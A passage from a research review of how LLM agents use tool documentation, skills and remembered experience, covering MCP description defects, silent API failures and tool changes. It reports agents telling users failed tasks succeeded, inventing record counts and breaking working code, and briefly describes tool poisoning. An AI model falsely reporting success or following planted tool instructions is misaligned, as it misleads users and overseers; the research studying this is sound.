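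To estimate frequency, researchers have to count every pair, whatever its result. Chen and colleagues did this for 513 pairs from three benchmarks. Access to skills improved the result in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. The first two figures include some chance reversals, but these should be about equally common in both directions, so the net gain of 5 points is more reliable than either figure alone. The balance depends on the model. On BFCL, skills helped Qwen3-14B on 21 tasks and hurt it on 6, but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 5 and hurt it on 16.

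An agent chooses when to look for a skill, so comparing its scores on tasks where it used one with its scores on other tasks would give a false estimate of the skills' effect. In *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on Python exercises for which it had retrieved skills than on the others. But it scored 9.1 points lower on those same exercises than it did without access to skills. It had apparently searched for help on the easier exercises. The models are older and the library had only nine skills, so the size of the loss may not apply to current agents, but the first comparison would be flawed in the same way for any model.

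### Procedures, facts and warnings

How a skill works also matters for documentation, which mostly supplies facts. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs of each task: one with no help, one with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and one with a skill that a model had written from those records. A language model read excerpts from each trio of traces, 528 in all, and labelled how the skill had affected the run.

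| Label | What the skill did | Share of skill runs |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural anchor | Gave a usable order of steps, set of tools or plan for checking | 65.7% |
| Knowledge injection | Supplied a fact the agent lacked | 4.5% |
| Failure warning | Named a pitfall that the agent then avoided | Not reported |
| None | Had no meaningful use | Not reported |
| Counterproductive | Misled the agent or made the run worse | Not reported |

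The three labels without figures make up the remaining 29.8%, so the share of counterproductive skills is unknown. A separate classification of outcomes puts 10.0% of skill runs under "guidance misapplied or ignored". That figure doesn't show how often skills mislead agents, because it also counts runs in which the agent ignored the skill.

One trio of runs shows the effect of a procedural anchor. The agent had to speed up an online shop's checkout, which requests a user, some settings and a profile that depends on the user. With no help, the agent's checkout finished in 7 milliseconds, so fast that the test flagged it as possibly bypassing the external service. With the records of earlier runs, the agent requested the user and settings together and waited for both before requesting the profile. This took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. With the skill, the agent followed its advice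 to start a dependent request as soon as the result it needs arrives, and the checkout averaged 712 milliseconds and passed.

The 4.5% for knowledge injection is poor evidence that facts seldom matter. The model that wrote the skills was instructed to give ordered steps and leave out task-specific data, so procedures were bound to dominate. In SkillsBench, by contrast, the large gain on the hedge fund task seems to have come from facts about the regulator's API.

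The labels also contain errors. The judge classified 10.4% of the runs that received no skill as successes guided by one. A person checked the categories against a sample of traces but did not check the 528 final comparisons. These comparisons cover only 88 tasks, each with six versions of the skill. The average gain over runs without a skill was 2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero.

A controlled part of the study gives better evidence of how a skill can become misleading. Jiang and colleagues had a model write skills from five earlier runs, either with or without being told which runs had succeeded. When all five had succeeded, Codex passed about 76% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with either kind of skill. When two of the five had failed, Codex passed 78% with skills written by the model that was told the outcomes. It passed 59% with skills written by the model that wasn't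 told, about the same as with no skill. Without the outcomes, the model had presumably copied some of the mistakes into its instructions.

### Pools of 5 to 100 skills

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant skills mislead an agent that can choose among them. They put the right skill for each SkillsBench task in a folder of 5 to 100 skills and recorded which ones the agent inspected or used. The figures are averages for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.4.

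| | 5 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inspected or used skills that were the right one | 29.6% | 3.3% |
| Tasks completed | 36.4% | 39.3% |

The agents inspected far more irrelevant skills in the larger pools but completed about as many tasks. With 100 skills, only 0.7% of those Gemini inspected were right, although it found the right one in about two thirds of runs. This means it must have gone through most of the folder, unless the software that read the traces counted merely listing a skill as using it.

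This result seems to conflict with the SkillsInjector test, in which agents did worse with a whole skill library in the prompt. But those agents were weaker and received every skill, while the agents here could open a file and move on if it didn't fit. Jiang and colleagues report no runs without skills in this test, so the completion rate may also have stayed steady because the agents made little use of the right skill even in the smallest pool.

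## Surveys of the documentation that agents are given

Experiments on tool descriptions show how much harm a missing or wrong rule can do, but in several of them the researchers introduced the fault themselves. How often agents encounter such faults depends on the published documentation, and several surveys have counted its defects. Their headline figures range from 10% to 97% of tools, mainly because the surveys count different things.

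### Missing rules

The problem predates agents, and Huang summarises two studies of documentation for human programmers. Uddin and Robillard (2015) surveyed 323 software professionals at IBM, who complained more about content than about presentation. In 79 example comments, incompleteness and ambiguity came up 36 times, and all presentation problems together came up 25 times. Zhong and colleagues (2020) examined 5,334 parameters that carry a rule, such as a required format, in nine software libraries. The rule was only in the code for 86.2% of the parameters, only in the documentation for 10.3%, and in both for 3.5%.

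Such gaps matter more for an agent that calls a web service, because it usually can't look the rule up in the code.

Lu and colleagues checked which of their 17 documentation fields appear in 14 collections of tools used in research, with 24,955 tools in total.

| Field | Collections that include it |
|---|---|
| Tool's name and purpose | 14 |
| Parameter names and types | 13 |
| Parameter descriptions | 12 |
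| Which parameters are required | 10 |
| Description of returned values | 5 |
| Usage examples | 4 |
| Default values | 3 |
| Guidance on using the tool | 2 |
| Constraints on calling it | 2 |

Tool documentation nearly always includes the basic description of a call but rarely includes advice on using the tool. These findings are based on counts of collections, which vary widely in size. The *ToolLLM* collection alone holds 66% of the tools, while the two smallest collections hold 28 tools between them. A feature found in two of the 14 collections could therefore apply to most of the tools or almost none.

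Guo and colleagues classified individual descriptions from StableToolBench. Only 3.3% explained when to use the tool or when to choose another, 9.9% restricted the values of a parameter, 11.6% described the output, and 0.3% named another tool that supplies a required value. Huang cites this result as showing that fewer than 12% of real tool documents state constraints or scope. Huang's claim is broader than the evidence, because the sample covers only media and finance services from one benchmark.

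Surveys of MCP servers report even more gaps. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. The models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 on any quality counted as a defect. By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. The most common were unstated limitations (89.8%), missing guidance on use (89.3%) and poorly explained parameters (84.3%), and 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear.

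One of their examples closely resembles the parcel carrier's problem. A tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance had a description that mentioned a start and an end but did not name the two arguments or specify the date format. Someone later published a modified copy of the server whose description names both arguments and specifies a date format that starts with the year.

The 97.1% figure measures defects in tool descriptions, not how often agents fail. An Airbnb search tool was counted as defective because it scored 3, 2 and 3 for clarity of purpose, although an agent could probably guess what the tool does. When Hasan and colleagues rewrote descriptions to add the missing parts, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points.

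*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, covering 10,831 MCP servers. It used GPT-4o mini to compare tool descriptions with code and sort the problems into 18 types. In 3,093 cases the description didn't cover the returned value, and in 2,972 it didn't indicate when to use the tool. The most common problem, with 7,894 cases, was a repeated tool name, such as `read_file`. Such a name may be clear on one server and become ambiguous only when an agent connects to several. The paper treats some of these counts as numbers of tools and others as shares of servers, so they show which problems are common more reliably than how common each one is.

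### Descriptions that contradict the code

A false description gives an agent a reason to be confident where a missing rule would leave it to guess. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ToolRet, looked for contradictions between descriptions and code in 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. Their software gathers each tool's code, then asks a language model whether the description matches it and, separately, whether the description conflicts with it. If the answers disagree, the software uses a third prompt to decide between them.

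Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. One likely reason is that the Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, and some developers leave the comment out. Of the tools with a description, 1,907 (11.2%, or 9.93% of all tools) had one that contradicted the code. Contradictions appeared on 35% of servers, but 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

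These figures may be slightly low. People checked 200 tools that the software had marked as inconsistent and 200 that it had marked as consistent, and found that it was wrong about 8 in the first group and 5 in the second. The second error rate is smaller but applies to about 15,000 tools. Applying both rates to all the tools checked by the software gives roughly 2,200 contradictions, or 13% of the tools with a description, although five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

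The most common contradiction, at 35.4% of cases, was a tool described as doing something its code doesn't do. Undisclosed side effects accounted for another 24.8%. One tool described as a weather forecast looks up exchange rates, which an agent would probably notice from the result. Other cases are harder to notice. One trading tool is described as asking the user for approval before placing an order, but its code places the order immediately. A PDF converter described as local uploads the file to an outside service.

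Shi and colleagues attribute some contradictions to code that changed while its description stayed the same, but they do not count these cases separately, so the survey can't show how much documentation is outdated and how much was wrong from the start.

Schemas can be wrong too. Before running their tests, Guo and colleagues had to correct schemas in StableToolBench that omitted required parameters, listed parameters the server did not support, or gave the wrong type. In BFCL, Huang found a database tool whose answer key requires a `nickname` argument that the schema doesn't contain. The user supplied the nickname in seven of eight requests, but neither of the two models tested answered any of them correctly.

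### Rules that only a reader can apply

Whether an agent learns of its mistake depends partly on whether the rule it broke is written in the API's schema or only in prose. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on production APIs in *SilentProbe*, after auditing 2,501 public API specifications with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a constraint that software could check, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric range, and 29.4% had no description. Many parameters, such as a free-text search term, need no constraint, so a better measure of what the schemas lack is the 40.1% of specifications that had at least one constraint in prose that was missing from the schema.

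They then tested live commercial services by comparing three calls for each parameter. The first omitted the parameter, the second gave it a valid value, and the third gave it a slightly wrong value that a model might plausibly write. These are results from one service that searches for people by seniority and company size:

| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
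| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Omitted | 160,884 |

None of the calls returned an error. The second appears to show that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third is worse because the service ignored the badly formatted range and returned people from companies of every size, and an agent might well accept such a long list of plausible results.

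The figures cited earlier from *Experience Rot* come from its main test, which covered 71 parameters from 27 vendors. All 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable constraint produced an error, while 44 of the 61 calls that broke a constraint stated only in prose failed silently. These counts exclude calls with altered values that the service understood correctly. Several calls could test the same parameter, so these are not counts of separate constraints.

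The clean result for machine-checkable constraints shows what a schema can do when software enforces it. All the calls went through Monid, a company that resells access to many services, and Monid's own software raised 110 of the 111 errors before the call reached the vendor. A vendor that receives calls directly might ignore its own schema. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and the sample contains only inexpensive, read-only services available through it.

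A checked schema also produces better error messages. Monid's rejections named the parameter and listed the allowed values, while all 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", from which an agent can't tell what to correct.

Li and colleagues also gave 12 models ordinary requests that required these services. The description of one parameter, a person's department, gave only one of the 18 accepted values, "executive", as an example. The service accepts `hr` but returns nothing for `human_resources`. The models failed silently on all 88 attempts. For two other parameters whose descriptions listed every value, only 9 of 178 attempts failed this way. After the researchers put the department values in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed silently.

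In longer runs, the agents could see the empty result and try again. Of 94 runs that ended with no records, 11 included a retry with a different value, and none succeeded. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a number.

Models can choose the wrong value when the documentation lists only some of the values a parameter accepts. The documentation for one car search described the condition parameter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts, and the search returned plausible but incorrect results.

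### One number with two meanings

Some mistakes pass validation against any schema, as the parcel carrier's swapped day and month would. Todoist, a to-do list app, gives each task a priority from 1 to 4. Xu and colleagues compared its API reference with two MCP servers for it by other developers. In some of these interfaces 1 is the highest priority, and in others it is 4. An agent that sends 1 for an urgent task will therefore give it the lowest priority in some of them.

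Weekday numbering has the same problem. Day 0 is Monday in Python's `weekday()` function but Sunday in JavaScript's `getDay()`. Experience with one interface may make an agent more confident about the wrong number in the other.

### Changes after release

Documentation that is correct at installation may not stay correct. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public directory where anyone can publish a server. In August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one version. Of those, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent by Kraishan's definition, meaning that the names stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

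That definition is broad enough to include a typo fix in a description. The servers with several versions are also a minority, and about 21% of the whole registry had changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) similarly reports that 75.2% of servers in the same registry never changed over an 89-day period. Many of those servers had little time to change, because the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers during the period.

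Neither study measures how often tool definitions change. The registry doesn't store them, and its descriptions each cover a whole server in at most 100 characters. To compare definitions, researchers have to install and query successive releases, as *SchemaCaps* (2026) does for 604 releases of 39 packages. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) finds that rewritten tool descriptions and new tools were the most common changes among servers published as packages on NPM, a software registry, while among servers hosted on the platform Smithery, changes to parameters were more common. There is still no good estimate of how likely a given tool's definition is to change within, say, a month.

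Even a record of every definition would miss some changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares releases that accept the same call but do different things with it. In GitHub's MCP server, a call that specifies only a name for a new repository creates a public one in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. The tool's definition also changed, so a careful client could have noticed. But DBHub, a database server, changed its behaviour between two releases without changing the schema. In read-only mode, the older release lets a certain call alter the database, and the newer one rejects the call.

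### Text written to mislead

Some descriptions contain an attack called tool poisoning, in which a server's author hides instructions to the model in the text about a tool so that the agent does something the user did not request. Researchers have shown that such attacks can work, but surveys have found little sign of obvious ones. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for known tool-poisoning patterns and found none, so the 95% interval for the share of servers with these patterns has an upper limit of 0.027%.

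The true limit is probably higher. The scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and finding no openly malicious descriptions in that many gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The scanner would also miss disguised instructions. Ordinary users of the registry are still much more likely to encounter an honest but wrong description than an openly malicious one. Shi and colleagues did not try to separate the two, since the same contradiction can be accidental or deliberate.

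Older software registries have added signatures, which tie a package to its publisher, and provenance records, which show the source code it was built from. Kraishan found these protections largely absent from the MCP ecosystem and recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and require fresh consent when a server moves to a different host. The consent requirement responds to the finding that 370 servers had moved to a new host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

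Until the registry changes, a client can pin a server. The client saves the server's host and a fingerprint of its package when the user first approves them, then warns the user if either changes. Pinning would flag the new DBHub release even though its schema is unchanged, but it can't detect new code on a remote server that keeps the same address.

Provenance checks don't test whether a description is true, because an honest publisher can sign a mistaken one. Security scanners do only a little better. The best of the four that Shi and colleagues tried flagged 50 of 197 manually confirmed contradictions.

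## Experiments in which the tool changes and the notes do not

Agents keep records of calls that worked, which saves them from working out the same call twice. A record may be an earlier turn of the conversation, a memory file or a skill. When a server changes a tool, the harness can fetch the new definition, but nothing corrects the agent's own notes. In the experiments in this section, the outdated information is in the prompt, whereas in the single-call tests by Ashik and colleagues it was in the model and the prompt held the correction.

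### A renamed field in a calendar

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such records in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. One run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash went like this:

1. A user asks for a meeting with Frank and Paul. The agent lists them under `attendees`, as the calendar requires, and the calendar stores both.
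2. The calendar renames the field to `guests`. The agent receives the new tool definition, which lists `guests` and not `attendees`.
3. The user asks for a 60-minute "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent writes `attendees` again.
4. The calendar ignores the unknown field, responds that it has accepted the request, and stores an event with no participants.
5. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

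When the same model got the same request and definition without the earlier task, it wrote `guests` and the calendar stored both people.

The main tests used seven changes of this kind.

| What changes | Version A | Version B | Can the tool definition show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | `attendees` | `guests` | Yes |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | Yes |
| Allowed values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | Yes |
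| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

All the changes are silent, meaning that a service responds to a request in the other version's form exactly as it would to a correct one. But the agent can always discover the mistake, because other tools show the stored values in plain terms, such as "Highest" or "Tuesday". A search tool also returns the current documentation.

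Each final task had three arms, in which agents had no experience with the tool, valid experience from a similar task on the same version, or outdated experience from a similar task on the other version. Agents did the earlier task themselves, and the researchers kept only successful attempts. The researchers tested every change in both directions, so a model's preference for one field name can't explain the results. Six models produced 12,624 runs, of which the researchers excluded 136, mostly because the agent never succeeded at the earlier task.

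### Success with outdated experience

| How the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the documentation, for a field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| From the tool definition as well | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| From the documentation, for the meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Only by checking the stored result | 63% | 100% | 23% |

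The documentation is complete in the first three rows, but in the last row it is incomplete in a way the surveys found to be common. For example, it specifies that a priority is an integer from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. The user stated the missing rule in the earlier request but not in the final one.

The second row is the most surprising result, because 69% of first attempts used the old form even though the agent had just received a definition containing the new field. The last row is easier to explain. An agent without experience had to guess, and it used the wrong meaning in 47% of first attempts. An agent with outdated experience used the wrong meaning every time, because it had an explicit rule from the user and no sign that it had changed. Relying on the rule was reasonable, and only checking the stored result could have revealed the problem.

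In the mail client, the researchers changed who receives a reply when the request doesn't specify recipients. This did no harm, because agents with outdated experience always specified them. The table omits this change.

Nearly all the failures also went unreported to the user. In 347 of 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task. The share was 92% when the documentation was incomplete.

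### Fewer lookups and no second look

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run when it was the only place that listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number could have changed. At most 6% of agents with experience searched before their first attempt, whether that experience was valid or outdated, and they mentioned the earlier task in their written reasoning about equally often in both cases. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that `duration_minutes` was no longer in the schema and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

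One successful call was enough to mislead the agents, even without old documentation earlier in the conversation. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent had looked nothing up, and it still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs.

A run's recovery depended almost entirely on whether the agent read the stored result back. When the tool definition showed the change or the documentation explained it, 97 runs used the old form and then read the result, and 94 of them succeeded. Another 184 used the old form without reading the result, and 183 failed. The models differed greatly in how often they read the result back.

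| Model | Read the result, complete documentation | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53% | 70% | 40% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23% | 25% | 2% |
| Inkling | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0% | 5% | 1% |

All the figures are for outdated experience, and those for complete documentation come from runs with typed tool definitions. The 23% average for incomplete documentation is not typical of any of the six models, because two of them account for nearly all the successes. A developer should therefore test whether a particular agent checks its work, rather than assume it will fail three times in four. The six models included no Claude, GPT or Gemini model, and all ran in a simple loop without the planning or checking steps that some harnesses add.

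Xu and colleagues also found that researchers can hide the problem by writing the record of the earlier task themselves. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when the record came from their own earlier task, and 58% of the time when researchers wrote it without a step that read the stored result. When researchers included that step, agents copied it and succeeded 88% of the time.

### Repeated use and other forms of memory

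More practice made the agents less careful. With complete documentation and typed definitions, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Lookups fell from 4% of runs to none. With valid experience, success stayed between 97% and 100%.

In another test, the final task needed information from the earlier one. The user might first name two people as "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with that panel. The record of the earlier task was either in the same conversation or in notes that the harness added to a new session.

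| Where the experience was | Valid | Outdated | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Memory file written by the agent | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| Best three entries retrieved from that file | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Reusable script and a note | 91% | 61% | 30 |

Outdated notes did less damage than the outdated conversation, and agents with notes searched the documentation more often than agents with the conversation (in 24% to 34% of runs, against 2%). In at least 95% of runs with either record, the first attempt included the right people or other details but passed them to the tool incorrectly. Agents without any record of the earlier task succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time. Deleting the old notes would have been worse than keeping them, because they also held facts about the user that were still true.

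### The cost of three remedies

A reminder pointing the agent to the documentation worked only when it was next to the request. Three other remedies depend less on position. The table shows their results when the conversation contains outdated experience. The last column gives the number of model calls per correct task.

| Remedy | Documentation | Success | Model calls | Calls per correct task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
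| None | Complete | 46% | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| Version number and update notice | Complete | 50% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Service returns what it stored | Complete | 79% | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Instruction to read the result and correct it | Complete | 91% | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| None | Incomplete | 23% | 4.8 | 21 |
| Instruction to read the result and correct it | Incomplete | 69% | 10.6 | 15 |

The notice gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation, but it barely helped. Labelling a memory file with the service's version reduced the loss only from 27 points to 20. An agent that sees a new version number still has to connect it with the call it is about to write.

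Telling the agent to read the result was the most successful remedy, but it took more than twice as many calls as working from valid experience, which needed about three. It still took fewer calls per correct task than doing nothing. That comparison applies only after the tool has changed. Xu and colleagues did not test the instruction with valid experience, and on most days an agent would be checking a call that still works.

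A service that returns the stored object avoids most of that overhead. With valid experience, agents using such a service needed 2.7 calls, slightly fewer than the usual 2.9. However, the agent still has to notice the discrepancy. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the response showed the wrong state and the agent did not try again. The service's owner also has to make the change, whereas anyone who controls the prompt can add an instruction.

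If the tool rejected unknown fields, using `attendees` would produce an ordinary error, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. Rejecting unknown fields would not catch a reversed priority scale. Agents may also skip checks that seem to take too many actions. Xu and colleagues cite a study of inherited notes in which agents rarely checked the original record when they could use only two of six actions for verification, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could use four.

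### Notes from earlier versions of a shop

*Experience Rot* changes one detail at a time, while *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes more of the environment. Its system, ProEvolve, starts with an online shop that has 51 tools and produces a chain of versions. It first adds a capability, such as payment by instalments, then adds shortcuts between existing data, and finally removes some tools. The result is 200 versions with 15 tasks each.

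After the removals, four of the five models scored 7 to 22 points lower than in the original shop, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher. GPT-5's average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6, and its success rate fell from 56% to 45%. The researchers attribute this to repeated calls to tools that no longer existed. Each version of the shop has its own tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

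Agents then received either full traces or summaries from earlier versions. Most models made fewer tool calls with this material, but their success stayed the same or fell. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both forms but made more calls. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with full traces but did worse with summaries, possibly because summarizing turns "this tool worked" into a general rule and drops the circumstances.

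The result points in the same direction as *Experience Rot*, but its cause is less certain because Li and colleagues compare old notes only with no notes. A fair test of outdated content would also include notes of the same kind from the current version. The benchmark does add a realistic case in which a tool is removed entirely, so no change to an old call can make it work.

### Changed servers without old notes

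*MCPEvol-Bench* tests agents on tools that change, but gives them no outdated notes. Its tasks use 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the servers' code over several rounds, choosing from 11 types of change, while keeping the original functions available. A language model scored 12 agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks, using the original servers and the versions from after three and five rounds of changes.

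After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while errors in call format hardly increased. Adding tools and rewriting their descriptions hurt performance most. With a memory module, GPT-5.4 scored 6.71 after the changes, compared with 6.24 without one.

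The benchmark's paper says the changes disrupt established workflows, but the agents received the current definitions and had no earlier workflow to disrupt. The scores more likely fell because the tasks suit the servers for which the researchers wrote them. A test with real older releases supports this. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with historical ones. Scores therefore fell whether the researchers moved the servers forwards through simulated changes or back to real earlier versions.

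A reasonable edit to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. In one case, a train-ticket tool accepted either a city's name or a station code, and its new description added that another tool could look up the codes. The agent followed this hint, searched only one station in each city instead of all of them, and missed trains. Its score fell from perfect to 5. Nothing in the description was false, so an agent may need retesting even after a correction to the documentation.

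### When the maintainers' own text is wrong

In *Experience Rot*, the outdated text was the agent's own experience. The official documentation stayed current throughout, though in some tests it omitted the relevant rule. No published experiment seems to test the most direct case, in which an agent retrieves a tool's official page and that page is wrong or describes an older version. Four other experiments test similar cases and differ mainly in how clearly the agent can see the error.

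*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest of these experiments. The original tool instructions stayed in the prompt while GPT-4 changed the tools' names, arguments and response formats on the server. Models trained only on unchanging tools did much worse, while models that had learned by trial and error in a changing environment adapted. The models tested are now old. The server also returned explicit errors, some of which named the replacement tool, so the results are evidence about recovery from visible failures.

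In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) used outdated lines from the instruction files of three open-source projects. Each line was correct when the maintainers wrote it and stayed in the file after the code changed. The researchers planted bugs and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, in 732 runs total.

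| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed with the old line | Bugs fixed with the corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The outdated lines did not reduce success. Agents discovered the errors as soon as they looked for the missing folder, and they usually found the new one within a few calls. No agent went to the file named in the third line because no task needed it, so a wrong line evidently matters only when a task depends on it.

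The outdated test command nearly caused silent failures. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the agents had shortened its output with another command, which reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. Sonnet used a median of 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show an effect.

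Sonnet did at least as much work when the command was removed as when it was left wrong, because it then had to figure out how to run the tests. No agent corrected the file. Agents followed an outdated path in 133 runs and mentioned the mismatch in the final message in only 21 of them, so the same problem would usually recur in the next session.

Outdated conventions are harder to detect because nothing fails when an agent follows them. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file requires one convention and the code uses another, such as `print` instead of logging. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex changed existing code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those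 runs broke existing tests.

The researchers then gave existing code precedence over documentation by adding a sentence to the user's instruction file. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting code. Version notices, which mention a change but don't specify which source to follow, had a much smaller effect on outdated experience.

The same rule could be harmful in a real project, where a team may write a new convention in its file before updating the old code. An agent that copies the code would then ignore the team's decision. The researchers had defined the file as outdated in the test projects, but the agents had no evidence of which source was newer. It was defensible for them to follow an explicit instruction, but they should not have broken working code.

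A faulty definition can also corrupt the notes that a system writes from experience. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) describes a tool for cancelling a device's timed switch whose schema did not match what the tool did, and every call failed. The system that wrote advice from these failures attributed them to the agent using the wrong device name and recommended an exact match. More experience could not correct this advice, because there was no successful call to compare against.

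### Outdated passages in question answering

Question-answering experiments test retrieved text more directly, though without tools. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then built questions from them. They scored each model as its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of harmful (incorrect or misleading) ones, counting an admission of ignorance as zero.

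| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One current, two irrelevant | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| One current, one outdated, one irrelevant | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |

Both rows have three passages, so the number of passages can't explain the drop. Irrelevant passages do little harm because they contain no answer to copy, whereas an outdated one contains a plausible answer to the exact question. The models often gave the outdated answer confidently when they received only that version, and were more likely to admit that they didn't know when they received neither version.

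The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The dates evidently weren't enough for these models. The order of the passages also mattered, but no order suited every model. The larger Llama scored 79.5 with the newest passage first and 54.0 with the oldest first, while Qwen scored 6.7 with the newest first and 52.2 with the oldest first.

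Filtering by date before the model sees the text only partly solves the problem. Without a preference for recent documents, the search engine's top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. With the preference, those figures fell to 50% and 70%, so it also removed many current documents. The models are small and date from 2024, so their scores aren't a guide to how a current agent would do. The retrieval problem is more likely to persist, because an old page and its replacement usually have nearly the same wording.

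### Tests that miss the change

An old program is also a record of how a tool used to work. When the software under it changes, a model can rewrite the program with the release notes in its prompt and still produce one that runs without an error but gives a wrong result. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how often such faulty repairs pass tests, using 73 tasks that involve upgrades to Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one documented change, an item in a list of named values appears as `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`.

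The researchers first listed possible repairs for each task and ran every one. A test that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single input based on the release note cut this to 6.5%, while the share of correct repairs that the test rejected stayed at 1.0%.

In the parcel lookup, whether a test catches a swapped day and month depends on the date chosen. A test with a parcel sent on 4 April would miss the mistake because both are 4, but a parcel sent on 3 April would expose it. Reading back the stored result has the same limitation, since even a careful agent can choose a case in which both versions agree.

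A model can write the revealing inputs itself. GPT-5.6-luna, which saw the release note but not the possible repairs, wrote up to three inputs per task, which reduced the share of accepted wrong repairs to 7.0%. The model also labelled each input by whether the old output still applied. When the researchers used only the inputs where the model said it did, the share was 15.7%, because the excluded inputs were often the ones that revealed the change.

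The results depend on how obviously wrong the repairs are. When Chen and colleagues added repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs, the test with the extra input still accepted 16.8% of these harder cases. They also let models write whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. Among wrong programs that ran without an error on typical inputs, adding one well-chosen input cut the share accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote few wrong programs.

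## Where in the prompt the documentation is placed

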